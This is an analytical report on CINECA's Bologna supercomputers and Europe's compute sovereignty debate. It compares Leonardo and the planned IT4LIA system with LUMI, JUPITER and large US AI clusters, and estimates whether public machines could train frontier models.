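# CINECA in Europe's compute sovereignty debate: Leonardo and IT4LIA beside LUMI, JUPITER and US GPU clusters

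## CINECA's machines and what compute sovereignty means

CINECA, an Italian consortium founded in 1969, operates Italy's main public supercomputers, most of them at the DAMA Tecnopolo, a research campus in Bologna. EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body, lists CINECA's 122 members as two ministries, 71 universities and 49 other public institutions, such as research organisations and university hospitals. The President of Italy inaugurated its best-known machine, Leonardo, in November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to CINECA's *HPC Annual Report 2024/25*, Leonardo received Europe's first wave of requests for public computing time to train generative models because it had the Nvidia chips that AI developers wanted.

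That drew CINECA into a political argument about compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. EU and Italian officials present the Bologna machines as part of a "sovereign" European infrastructure. Sceptics answer that a computer built with American chips cannot make Europe independent of the United States. The two sides agree about the hardware, and much of their disagreement is about what sovereignty covers.

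An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), that does most of the calculation in AI by running many operations in parallel. Training is the long, intensive computation that produces a model from data; *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares it to designing and prototyping an aircraft. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

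### EuroHPC and the AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) pools EU and national money, buys supercomputers jointly with participating countries and grants access to the machines. It has bought 12 so far. TED's *IT4LIA AI-Optimised Supercomputer* (2026), the award notice in the EU's procurement journal, names EuroHPC as both buyer and signatory for IT4LIA, the new AI supercomputer for Bologna. EuroHPC pays half of the EUR 290 million cost from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, and Italy's Ministry of University and Research and its National Cybersecurity Agency co-fund the machine. CINECA hosts and operates it.

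In Bologna, "publicly owned" means that an EU body buys the computer, EU and Italian taxpayers pay for it, and a public consortium runs it. EuroHPC and CINECA share the decision about who may use Leonardo, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Awards Contract for LISA* (2025). Some of the computing time is allocated through European calls and some through Italian ones.

EuroHPC funds 19 AI Factories, centres that give start-ups, small firms and researchers computing time and support. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* notes that Nvidia uses the same phrase for data centres that run on its hardware. EuroHPC selected Italy's AI Factory, IT4LIA, in December 2024, and it has worked mainly from Leonardo since April 2025. By March 2026 IT4LIA had supported 461 AI projects with 38 million GPU hours, according to CINECA's supercomputing director in Scipione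 (2026), *AI Factories and High Performance Computing*. EuroHPC JU's profile of IT4LIA also lists dataset catalogues, bias tests, help with the EU's AI Act and money for up to 30 proofs of concept a year. IT4LIA targets farming and food, earth sciences, cybersecurity and manufacturing.

CINECA coordinates IT4LIA, whose foreign partners are Slovenia's academic network ARNES, Advanced Computing Austria and the Austrian Institute of Technology. The Italian funders include the ministry, the cybersecurity agency, the Emilia-Romagna Region, the nuclear physics institute INFN, the weather agency ItaliaMeteo, the AI4I institute and the Bruno Kessler Foundation.

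CINECA puts IT4LIA's total budget at EUR 430 million, and the contract for the system equals about two thirds of that. The University of Bologna lists a separate EU grant of EUR 15 million that runs from April 2025 to March 2028. CINECA calls IT4LIA the largest AI Factory backed by a single member state, though it acknowledges that the Finnish-led consortium has slightly more money. The "single state" label may not be strictly accurate, since Scipione's slides list contributions from Austria and Slovenia.

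### Who built what in Bologna

The French company Atos built Leonardo. Each server in its main AI partition has one Intel processor and four customised Nvidia A100 accelerators. In May 2025 EuroHPC ordered an AI upgrade, LISA, from Eviden, the Atos division that made Leonardo. The supplier was called Bull by the time LISA opened on 11 June 2026, and by September the French government had renationalised it, according to Kelly (2026) in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. EuroHPC JU's *Inauguration of SOL, a New Quantum Computer Together with LISA* (2026) gives LISA's cost as EUR 50 million, including operation and support. EuroHPC, the Italian ministry and ICSC, Italy's national supercomputing centre, paid for it. EuroHPC had scheduled the upgrade for late 2025, but at the opening it expected users to get access in summer 2026.

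The IT4LIA system relies more on American technology. All five bidders had a registered office in the European Economic Area, but European registration is weak evidence of where the technology comes from. The winner, E4 Computer Engineering, a small firm from Scandiano in Emilia-Romagna, led a joint tender with Dell SpA, the Milan-registered arm of the American manufacturer. E4 integrates the machine, Dell manufactures it, and Nvidia supplies the processors, the GB200-generation accelerators and the network that links them.

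Unlike the rest of the system, one inference-only partition will include accelerators from Axelera AI and processors designed by SiPearl, both European companies. EuroHPC gave no figure for that partition's share of the machine.

The delivery date has moved more than once. In its profile of IT4LIA, EuroHPC promised the new system from the beginning of 2026. A CINECA schedule from September 2025 (Bassini, 2025) set the contract for January 2026 and the start of production for November 2026. EuroHPC concluded the contract on 14 April 2026, about three months behind that schedule, and announced it on 22 April. In June it described the system as "currently being deployed" but gave no completion date, so November 2026 is still the most recent target date. If production starts ten months after the contract, as in Bassini's schedule, users would get the machine in about February 2027.

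CINECA will also host INNOVATE, a small industrial machine with a different funding model. EuroHPC JU (2026) opened the tender for it in July 2026. The EU contributes 35% of the EUR 11.6 million budget. A consortium that includes the insurer Unipol and the gas network company Snam pays the rest and will operate the system.

### Location, ownership and chip supply

Compute sovereignty is a state's or the EU's control over the computing its AI depends on. A country can have it in some respects but not others. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes three aspects: "how much AI compute a country has on its territory", the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and that of the vendors whose accelerators the data centres use.

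The researchers applied this to nine large cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. IT Pro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centres, had AI accelerators, and that these 132 were in only 33 countries. The EU had 27 of them, the United States 26 and China 22. By location, the EU and the United States are therefore about equal, though the count doesn't measure the size of each region. When the researchers also required a domestically owned operator, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualified. The census covers only commercial cloud providers, so it excludes machines like Leonardo.

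Ownership affects which states have jurisdiction over a machine. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two relevant principles of international law. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens on its soil, while the nationality principle gives it authority over its own companies even when they act abroad, and both can apply to the same building. The US CLOUD Act relies on the nationality principle. It compels American providers to disclose data in their control wherever they store it, as Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* explains.

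Richardson and colleagues assembled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States to see how often this situation arises. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. The researchers call this an initial estimate. They relied on public reports up to the third quarter of 2024, used investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. They also warn that a legal claim does not by itself provide actual control, which depends on enforcement power and on whether the company cooperates.

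Who operates a data centre is therefore a separate question from who owns it. The table applies these distinctions to four cases.

| Case | Location | Ownership and operation | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | Bologna | Public; CINECA operates | Nvidia (US) |
| IT4LIA system | Bologna | Public; CINECA operates | Nvidia (US), plus Axelera AI (European) for some inference |
| Eni's HPC6 and HPC7 | Italy | Eni, an Italian energy company | AMD (US) |
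| A US hyperscaler's data centre in the EU | EU | American company | Mostly Nvidia, some in-house American designs |

A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud data centres at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Its European data centre and Leonardo are both in the EU and run on American accelerators. They differ only in who owns and operates them, and anyone who calls Leonardo sovereign is relying on that difference. Commercial "sovereign cloud" products try to narrow the difference through contracts and technical design. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these products add some domestic control but often rearrange the customer's dependence.

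Judging compute sovereignty only by nationality ignores who can use a machine. Eni's two supercomputers both rank above Leonardo in TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), the June edition of the world supercomputer ranking. They are in Italy, belong to an Italian company, and depend on American chips as much as Leonardo does. But Eni bought them for its own use, and universities and start-ups have no public call through which to apply for time on them. Leonardo is more useful to most Italian users because there is a public duty to share it.

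### The dependence on American chips

If a European group trains a model on compute rented from an American cloud company, the US government can try to stop it through that company. Richardson and colleagues point out that operators can regulate chips already in place abroad by keeping records of use, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Washington doesn't have this option with Leonardo in Bologna, because CINECA is the operator. Export controls remain, but they apply mainly to sales, and Leonardo's chips reached Italy years ago.

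The best argument that a public machine with foreign chips is still sovereign in a useful sense is that Europeans decide who gets computing time, no American company holds the users' data, and no outside provider can switch the service off remotely. According to *The Sovereignty Paradox*, by the consultancy Axon Partners Group, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for users worldwide. That order would not have affected a European team running its own model on Leonardo.

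*Sovereign AI* (2025) counts chip fabrication as part of true AI sovereignty and notes that American firms design most advanced AI chips, while factories in Taiwan and South Korea make them. The next machine's Axelera AI and SiPearl partition meets this standard only in part, because chips designed in Europe are not necessarily made there. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) adds that export controls and sanctions have already shown how outside decisions can restrict access to compute.

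Supercomputers age quickly, so this exposure recurs. CINECA began dismantling Marconi, an earlier system, in 2024 and chose Pitagora to replace it. Leonardo's A100 accelerators are two Nvidia generations behind those in the IT4LIA system, and *AI Sovereignty* describes even the generation in between, the H100, as close to the end of its life. The 72-month contract for the IT4LIA system covers both purchase and maintenance. The system's owner will probably need parts and technical support from Dell and Nvidia throughout that period, and will probably have to buy a new system at the end.

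Software narrows the choice further. In its annual report, CINECA judges the AMD chips in Finland's LUMI less effective than Leonardo's Nvidia chips at meeting demand for AI computing, but CINECA runs the rival machine and gives no reason. The usual explanation is that developers wrote most AI code for Nvidia's programming tools first, and moving it takes work. AMD has no such handicap in scientific computing, where its chips power four of the ten fastest machines on the June 2026 list. Switching to AMD would still leave Europe dependent on a US company. Supply has also become concentrated. In July, EuroHPC JU ordered the supercomputer for Luxembourg's AI Factory from the same three companies, E4, Dell and Nvidia (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

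Few defenders of public compute deny any of this. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) expects Europe to stay dependent on others for semiconductors, and recommends stricter procurement terms, open software and interoperable systems so that buyers can change supplier. Brookings (2026) calls the general approach "managed interdependence", which means mapping dependencies layer by layer and diversifying where feasible. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* makes the most specific claim for machines like Leonardo, arguing that a modest amount of compute under pooled public control can make dependence reversible, because a government with no fallback can be ignored when its rules matter most.

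The reply succeeds for ownership and operation. CINECA can keep running its existing machines through a trade dispute, at least until parts run out, which gives Europe several years to respond. The reply is much weaker on chip supply, where reversibility requires an alternative supplier. Europe has a state-owned system builder in Bull, and the IT4LIA system includes a first inference partition with European accelerators, but the Bologna machines contain no European accelerator for training. A fallback also needs enough capacity. If public machines could absorb only a small fraction of the work that European firms now run on American clouds, those firms would have little choice in a dispute, whatever the legal status of the computers in Bologna.

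## How Leonardo and IT4LIA compare in size with LUMI, JUPITER and US clusters

For AI work, Leonardo is about as large as Finland's LUMI and about a fifth the size of Germany's JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. The IT4LIA system should bring Bologna roughly level with JUPITER. The largest American AI clusters have perhaps 40 times the capacity of the whole Bologna site.

The speeds in official announcements are hard to compare because they measure different things. EuroHPC advertises 160 exaflops for the IT4LIA system and one exaflop for JUPITER, but JUPITER is probably slightly faster when both are measured the same way.

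### What an exaflop counts

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is how many a machine does per second. A teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s, a petaflop/s is 10^15 and an exaflop/s is 10^18. These units don't specify how precise the numbers are, and precision makes a large difference to speed.

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a huge system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 digits. Climate and fluid simulations need that accuracy because they repeat calculations so many times that rounding errors can build up. "Exascale" refers to speed at this 64-bit precision, and JUPITER qualifies because it reached 1,000 petaflop/s on Linpack.

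Neural networks tolerate much coarser numbers. Developers train models mostly with 16-bit and increasingly with 8-bit numbers, and often run finished models at 8 or even 4 bits. Each halving of the number length roughly doubles a modern accelerator's speed, and going from 64 to 16 bits increases it far more because accelerators have dedicated circuits for AI arithmetic. Frontier, an American government machine, reaches 1.353 exaflop/s on Linpack and 11.4 on HPL-MxP, a related test that does most of its work at lower precision, according to IT Brief UK. China's LineShine, which has no accelerators, gains much less. It leads the Linpack ranking with 2.198 exaflop/s but comes fourth on HPL-MxP with 7.92, according to TOP500 (2026).

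Linpack and HPL-MxP scores are measurements, while the AI speeds in press releases are usually theoretical peaks, which manufacturers calculate by multiplying the number of chips by the highest speed on the data sheet. Real programs run slower. JUPITER's Linpack score is 82% of its 64-bit peak, and Microsoft's Eagle reaches 66% of its own.

Nvidia's peak speeds often include a further doubling for "sparsity". Its recent chips can skip half the multiplications in a calculation if two of every four numbers in the model are zero. Developers rarely train models this way, so the "dense" speed, which excludes this doubling, is a better guide to training capacity.

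Counting accelerators avoids the problem of numerical precision but treats old and new chips as equal. By Nvidia's specifications, one GB200-generation GPU peaks at about 2,500 teraflop/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, eight times the 312 of a standard A100.

### Checking the advertised figures

Leonardo's advertised 10 exaflops almost certainly includes sparsity, so its dense peak is about 5 exaflop/s. The figure dates from its launch publicity, which Digitalisation World's *CINECA to build the world's fastest AI supercomputer* repeated. EuroHPC JU still lists "up to 10 exaflops" at 16-bit precision from 13,824 GPUs. That is 723 teraflop/s per GPU, more than twice the dense speed of a standard A100 and somewhat above its 624 teraflop/s with sparsity. Leonardo uses a customised, faster A100, which probably explains the excess over 624 but could not explain a doubling of the dense speed.

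LISA, Leonardo's AI upgrade, has 166 servers with eight GPUs each, for a total of 1,328 GPUs. Bassini gives its speed as 5 exaflop/s at 8-bit precision, or about 3,800 teraflop/s per GPU. Nvidia rates its H100 at 3,958 teraflop/s with sparsity, so LISA's GPUs are probably from the same generation, Hopper. If so, LISA's dense 16-bit peak is about 1.3 exaflop/s.

The IT4LIA system takes more inference, because EuroHPC JU announced "more than 160 Exaflops of peak AI inference performance" without a precision or a GPU count. Nvidia's highest rating for one of the system's GB200-generation GPUs, whose chip design is called Blackwell, is about 20 petaflop/s, at 4-bit precision with sparsity. At that rate, 160 exaflops requires 8,000 GPUs. Any other reading needs more:

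| How EuroHPC might have counted 160 exaflops | Peak per GPU (petaflop/s) | GPUs required |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit with sparsity | 20 | 8,000 |
| 4-bit dense | 10 | 16,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 10 | 16,000 |
| 8-bit dense | 5 | 32,000 |

CINECA's plans for the site best fit the lowest count for the new machine. In its profile of the Italian AI Factory, EuroHPC anticipated "over 20,000 GPUs" across all the site's machines. Leonardo and LISA have 15,152 between them, and CINECA's *GAIA Cloud* lists another 256 in the site's cloud system, which leaves at least 4,600 for the new machine. If it had 8,000, the site would have about 23,400, which fits "over 20,000". If it had 16,000, the total would be more than 31,000, which CINECA would be unlikely to describe as "over 20,000".

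The profile predates the contract, however, and the original plan may have been smaller. Bassini's slides from September 2025 list the future system at more than 50 exaflops at 8-bit precision. With sparsity, that would take about 5,000 GPUs, close to the 4,600 left over from the site total. Either the winning bid offered more hardware than CINECA had planned, or the 160 exaflops includes something besides the Nvidia GPUs, such as the European inference partition.

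Prices give no firm GPU count for the IT4LIA system. Sweden's Mimer AI Factory paid around EUR 30 million for a system with 400 GPUs of the same generation, according to NAISS's *Bull to deliver AI-optimised supercomputer for Mimer AI Factory*. At that rate, IT4LIA's EUR 290 million would buy only about 3,900. But Mimer's order is small, so fixed costs make up more of its price, and it includes large-scale storage. LISA cost about EUR 38,000 per GPU, including operation and support, and IT4LIA would cost a similar EUR 36,000 per GPU if it had 8,000. Eight thousand is therefore a plausible estimate, though the true number could be further below it than above it.

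On that estimate, the IT4LIA system has a dense 16-bit peak of about 20 exaflop/s. JUPITER's peak can be calculated from its TOP500 entry, which lists 4,801,344 cores. Each GH200 chip counts as 204 of these (72 processor cores and 132 GPU units), so JUPITER ran the TOP500 test on 23,536 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at 989 teraflop/s, which gives a dense 16-bit peak of about 23 exaflop/s.

The apparent ratio of 160 to 1 between IT4LIA and JUPITER comes almost entirely from the choice of number format. At 64-bit precision, Blackwell GPUs reach only about 40 teraflop/s each, which gives the IT4LIA system a peak of about 0.32 exaflop/s. If it ran Linpack as efficiently as JUPITER, it would score about 260 petaflop/s, only slightly more than Leonardo. At 8-bit precision with sparsity, JUPITER's peak is about 93 exaflop/s.

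### The European machines side by side

An asterisk in the table marks a value calculated or inferred from chip specifications, and a dash means there is no reliable figure. Ranks are from the November 2026 TOP500.

| Machine | Accelerators | Linpack, petaflop/s (rank) | Dense 16-bit peak, exaflop/s | Power, MW | Cost, EUR million | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | 13,824 Nvidia A100 (customised) | 241.2 (13th) | 5* | 7.5 | 120 | November 2022 |
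| LISA | 1,328* Nvidia, probably Hopper* | – | 1.3* | – | 50 | June 2026 |
| IT4LIA system | About 8,000* Nvidia Blackwell | – | 20* | – | 290 | Target November 2026; early 2027 more likely* |
| LUMI | About 11,900 AMD MI250X | 379.7 (11th) | 4.6* | 7.1 | 145 | 2022 |
| LUMI-AI | AMD MI430X | Nearly double LUMI's | 46* | – | 388 | Second half of 2027 |
| JUPITER | 23,536* Nvidia GH200 | 1,000 (5th) | 23* | 15.8 | 273 | September 2025 |

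The costs are contract values and don't all cover the same things. LISA's includes operation, for example, while the figures for Leonardo and JUPITER exclude running costs, which are of the same order as the purchase price.

LUMI, in Finland, is 57% faster than Leonardo on Linpack, the benchmark used for the TOP500 ranking, but the two have nearly equal dense 16-bit peak performance. LUMI is therefore much the larger machine for simulation, but not for AI. Machines with equal peaks can still train models at different speeds, because software, memory and the network between chips also matter.

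LUMI-AI, LUMI's planned successor, is to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity but nearly double its traditional computing speed, according to CSC's *Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*. CSC, the Finnish centre that hosts both machines, explains that new GPU designs have improved much more at AI tasks than at the high-precision arithmetic used in simulations. Ten times LUMI's dense peak would be about 46 exaflop/s, twice JUPITER's, but neither CSC nor EuroHPC JU (2026) specifies the precision behind "tenfold". If they compared LUMI's 16-bit speed with LUMI-AI's 8-bit speed, the like-for-like gain would be about fivefold.

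LUMI and Leonardo are slipping down the TOP500 ranking. LUMI spent four years in the top ten before falling to 11th in June 2026, as LUMI (2026) reported. Leonardo was 12th in June and dropped a place in November when the South Korean machine HANGANG entered above it with 342.6 petaflop/s, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026). LISA first appeared on the November list, as a separate system, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

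That release presents the rankings as proof of Europe's strength. The claim is fair for public scientific computing, since JUPITER ranks fifth in the world, behind four US and Chinese machines. But the rankings are a poor guide to AI capacity because the largest AI machines are not on them.

### Why the largest AI clusters are missing from the TOP500

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary. A national laboratory gains prestige from a high rank and can use it to justify public spending. Most companies with expensive clusters don't submit them, because they would have to interrupt paid or internal work to run a test that has little to do with their business, and the result would reveal their capacity to competitors.

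Microsoft made an exception for Eagle, a system in its Azure cloud that ranks seventh with 561.2 petaflop/s. Its core count corresponds to 14,400 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Eagle dates from 2023, and Microsoft has built much larger systems since.

Eagle's Linpack score, about 39 teraflop/s per H100, can be used to estimate where an unlisted cluster would rank. By early 2025 Colossus, the Memphis cluster where Elon Musk's xAI trains its Grok models, had about 200,000 accelerators of the same generation. At Eagle's rate per chip it would have scored about 7.8 exaflop/s, more than three times the score of LineShine, which ranked first. Efficiency usually drops as a machine grows, so the real score would be lower, but Colossus would very probably still have come first. By ServerNews' count, all 500 listed machines together reached 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026.

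The November list had only 27 new systems, despite the largest expansion of computing capacity in history. TOP500 calls that number the lowest ever recorded "by a wide margin". Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, connects the slowdown with AI data centres, which are absorbing the new hardware.

### The size of the US clusters

Analysts often compare AI clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak speed. The table converts using dense 16-bit speed. The American figures come from company announcements and outside estimates, which are less reliable than a Linpack measurement. Those for Colossus and Rainier are from 2025, so they understate what the companies have now.

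| Cluster | Accelerators | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardo | 13,824 A100 | 5,000 | 7.5 MW |
| JUPITER | 23,536 GH200 | 23,500 | 15.8 MW |
| Leonardo, LISA and IT4LIA system together | About 23,000 | 27,000 | – |
| Microsoft's Eagle (2023) | 14,400 H100 | 14,400 | – |
| xAI's Colossus (early 2025) | 200,000, mostly H100 | 200,000 | About 300 MW |
| Amazon's Project Rainier, for Anthropic (October 2025) | Nearly 500,000 Trainium2 | 340,000 | – |
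| OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (full plan) | About 400,000 GB200-generation | 1,000,000 | About 1.2 GW |

Project Rainier uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, each about two thirds as fast as an H100. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme with Oracle and other partners. The Abilene site's developer planned eight buildings with up to 50,000 GPUs each. The completed site would have about 38 times the capacity of the three Bologna machines and about 43 times that of JUPITER.

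An independent trend gives a similar figure for late 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025) analyzed about 500 AI machines and found that the performance of the leading ones had doubled every nine months since 2019, while their power needs had doubled every year. If those rates continued from Colossus in March 2025, the leading cluster in December 2026 would have about one million H100-equivalents and draw about 1 GW. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows the largest sites through satellite images and permits, forecast in November 2025 that five US campuses would reach roughly 1 GW during 2026: Abilene, xAI's Colossus 2, Meta's Prometheus, Microsoft's site in Fayetteville, Georgia, and Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Large construction projects often run late, but a delay of some months would not change the order of magnitude.

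Power is a useful check on size because companies can't easily hide it. Leonardo and JUPITER together drew about 23 MW in their Linpack runs. A 1 GW campus has more than 40 times that power, though its figure also covers cooling and other equipment. Newer chips do more AI work per watt, so comparing power alone understates how far the older European machines trail the American ones.

The full size of a US cluster usually overstates the compute a company devotes to a single model, since the company also has to serve customers and run experiments. But EuroHPC and CINECA divide Leonardo among hundreds of projects, so any one European developer gets an even smaller share.

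### Europe's share of AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025. The figure is based on ownership, so it includes chips those companies have installed abroad, some of them in Europe.

Supercomputers in the United States had about 75% of the total performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in March 2025, and those in China had 15%, which left about 10% for all other countries. A Federal Reserve staff note from October 2025, using Epoch AI's data, put the EU's share at about 5%. These percentages are rough, because the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and is more likely to miss systems with secretive owners. Europe's share by ownership is probably lower than its share by location, because American companies operate some of the largest data centres in Europe.

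Pilz and colleagues also found that companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Europe's strength is in public machines, whose share fell. Its public bodies continued to buy large machines, but private companies elsewhere began to spend on a scale no European research budget has matched. Marchandon's *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity* reports that LUMI-AI, at EUR 387.8 million, is the largest order Bull has ever received. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on chips for Abilene alone.

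New European orders will narrow the gap only slightly. NVIDIA (2026) counts 800 "AI exaflops" deployed or announced in Europe within a year and says it supplies over 90% of the continent's "AI factory buildout". It doesn't define an AI exaflop, but 800 would equal about 100,000 H100-equivalents (40,000 Blackwell GPUs) if measured at 4-bit precision with sparsity, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents if measured at 8-bit precision with sparsity. Colossus alone had reached the larger size by early 2025.

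## Whether public European supercomputers can train frontier models

Europe's fastest public supercomputers could train a model on the scale of the best models of 2023, but not those of 2026. Developers get only a small part of a machine, so the models they have trained on EuroHPC systems are much smaller than the hardware would allow.

EU institutions have given different accounts of what these machines can train. In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model with EuroHPC computing time. In the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen promised a frontier model that would show "we can match the best". Five months earlier, EU governments had been more cautious in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026).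 Its preamble describes the most advanced AI Factories as suited to "mainly middle-range AI models" and says the next frontier models are expected to need at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful of them have. An earlier Council draft described machines with up to 25,000 processors as "only capable of developing middle-range AI models".

Virkkunen's view depends on three premises: that the machines are fast enough, that a developer can get enough time on one, and that pretraining accounts for most of the compute that frontier work needs. Pretraining is the first and longest training run, in which a model learns from a very large body of text.

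### Raw speed

The compute for pretraining a language model is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training text. Training time is then:

time = training FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a machine's peak speed achieved in practice, and 40% is a good result for a large run. At that utilisation, all of Leonardo would need 10^25 ÷ (5×10^18 × 0.4) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this poses systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as much to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

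Frontier training runs have grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers rarely publish their training compute, but cluster sizes give a rough upper estimate for late 2026. One million H100-equivalents, about the size of the largest US sites, would perform about 3×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI's long-run trend of four- to fivefold annual growth in frontier training compute gives a slightly higher number.

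The table shows how long each machine would take if one developer had all of it, using the dense 16-bit peaks estimated above.

| Machine | 10^25 FLOP (AI Act threshold) | 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 3×10^27 FLOP (possible 2026 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUMI | 63 days | 9 years | 52 years |
| Leonardo | 58 days | 8 years | 48 years |
| IT4LIA system | 14 days | 2 years | 12 years |
| JUPITER | 13 days | 21 months | 10 years |
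| LUMI-AI (planned) | 6 days | 10 months | 5 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers could at best halve these times on the newer machines, but Leonardo's A100 accelerators don't support the 8-bit format that developers use for training.

Measured speeds roughly confirm the shorter times. *open-sci-ref-0.02* (Nezhurina, Raj et al., 2025) reports training speeds for small language models on several European supercomputers. The largest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, ran at 184 to 201 teraflop/s per GPU on Leonardo and 370 on JUPITER. If every GPU in each machine kept up that pace, Leonardo would reach 10^25 FLOP in 42 to 46 days and JUPITER in 13. But the runs used only 252 GPUs on Leonardo and 128 on JUPITER. Larger runs are usually slower per GPU, because the chips spend more time waiting for each other and hardware fails more often.

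The best evidence at larger scale comes from Alps, Switzerland's national supercomputer, which is outside EuroHPC but has the same type of accelerator as JUPITER. *Apertus* (2025) describes training an open 70-billion-parameter model on Alps, using 6.74×10^24 FLOP and around 6 million GPU-hours. That is about 310 teraflop/s per GPU, or 32% of peak. The developers estimate that the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs once overheads are included, which lowers utilisation to 21%. At 21% utilisation, JUPITER would need 23 days for 10^25 FLOP.

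Some projects get much less out of the hardware. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that training a French model with 7 billion parameters on about 2.3 trillion tokens took 574,564 H100 GPU-hours. By the formula above, the training ran at about 5% of the chips' peak speed.

Better training methods can reduce the compute a good model needs. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with only about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and it performed close to the leading models of the time. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Leonardo could in principle have done the pretraining in 19 days, so a machine of its size can produce a very good model. But richer companies can use the same methods with a hundred times the compute, so efficiency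 alone doesn't keep a small developer at the frontier.

### Getting time on a machine

EuroHPC controls a share of each machine's time in proportion to the EU's contribution to its cost. For Leonardo, LUMI and JUPITER, that share is about half, and the host countries control the rest. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) reserves up to 30% of EuroHPC's share for AI projects in industry and up to 25% for AI in science.

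If the 30% ceiling applied evenly to every EuroHPC machine, companies using EuroHPC's share of Leonardo would together get about 15% of the machine, or 18 million GPU-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, that is 9.5×10^24 FLOP. A single company that received all of those hours would need just over a year to reach the AI Act threshold.

In 2024, before the AI Factories opened, AI received 14.2% of the computing time that CINECA allocated across all its systems. Particle physics received 21.9% and nuclear fusion 14.3%. Industrial projects in any field received about 5%.

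Developers apply through calls that differ in size and speed:

| Access mode | Intended users | Size of award | Duration | Time to decision or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms, start-ups and new users | Small | 1–3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms and start-ups with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a cut-off date |
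| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and firms in EU research projects | Fixed | 6 months | 1 month after a cut-off date |
| Extreme Scale | Any field, including industry | Largest | 12 months | About 6 months |

According to LUMI, small firms and start-ups pay nothing, while larger companies can buy time commercially. EuroHPC JU requires applicants to be established in the EU or an associated country, acknowledge the award in their publications and submit a final report. The award covers only computing time, so applicants must pay for staff and data.

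Start-ups can get a modest amount of computing time quickly, but the limits on large awards are a bigger obstacle to frontier training. EuroHPC's terms for Large Scale access, as reproduced on the funding-listings website Granted, cap awards on Spain's MareNostrum 5 at 339,000 GPU-hours a month, equivalent to 464 GPUs running continuously. According to the same notice, MareNostrum 5 and LUMI's GPU partition were closed to new awards because of "exceptionally high demand".

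The scheduling rules are also designed for many users. According to its user guide, CINECA limits a job on Leonardo to 24 hours and, in the queue for large jobs, to 256 servers (1,024 GPUs). A developer can save its progress and start another job the next day, but a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than two years on that many GPUs.

EuroHPC has so far awarded projects much less computing time than a frontier training run uses. According to CINECA, 18 projects received a total of 900,000 node-hours in 2024 under EuroHPC's call for AI and data-intensive projects. At four GPUs per node, or server, the average award was equivalent to 200,000 GPU-hours.

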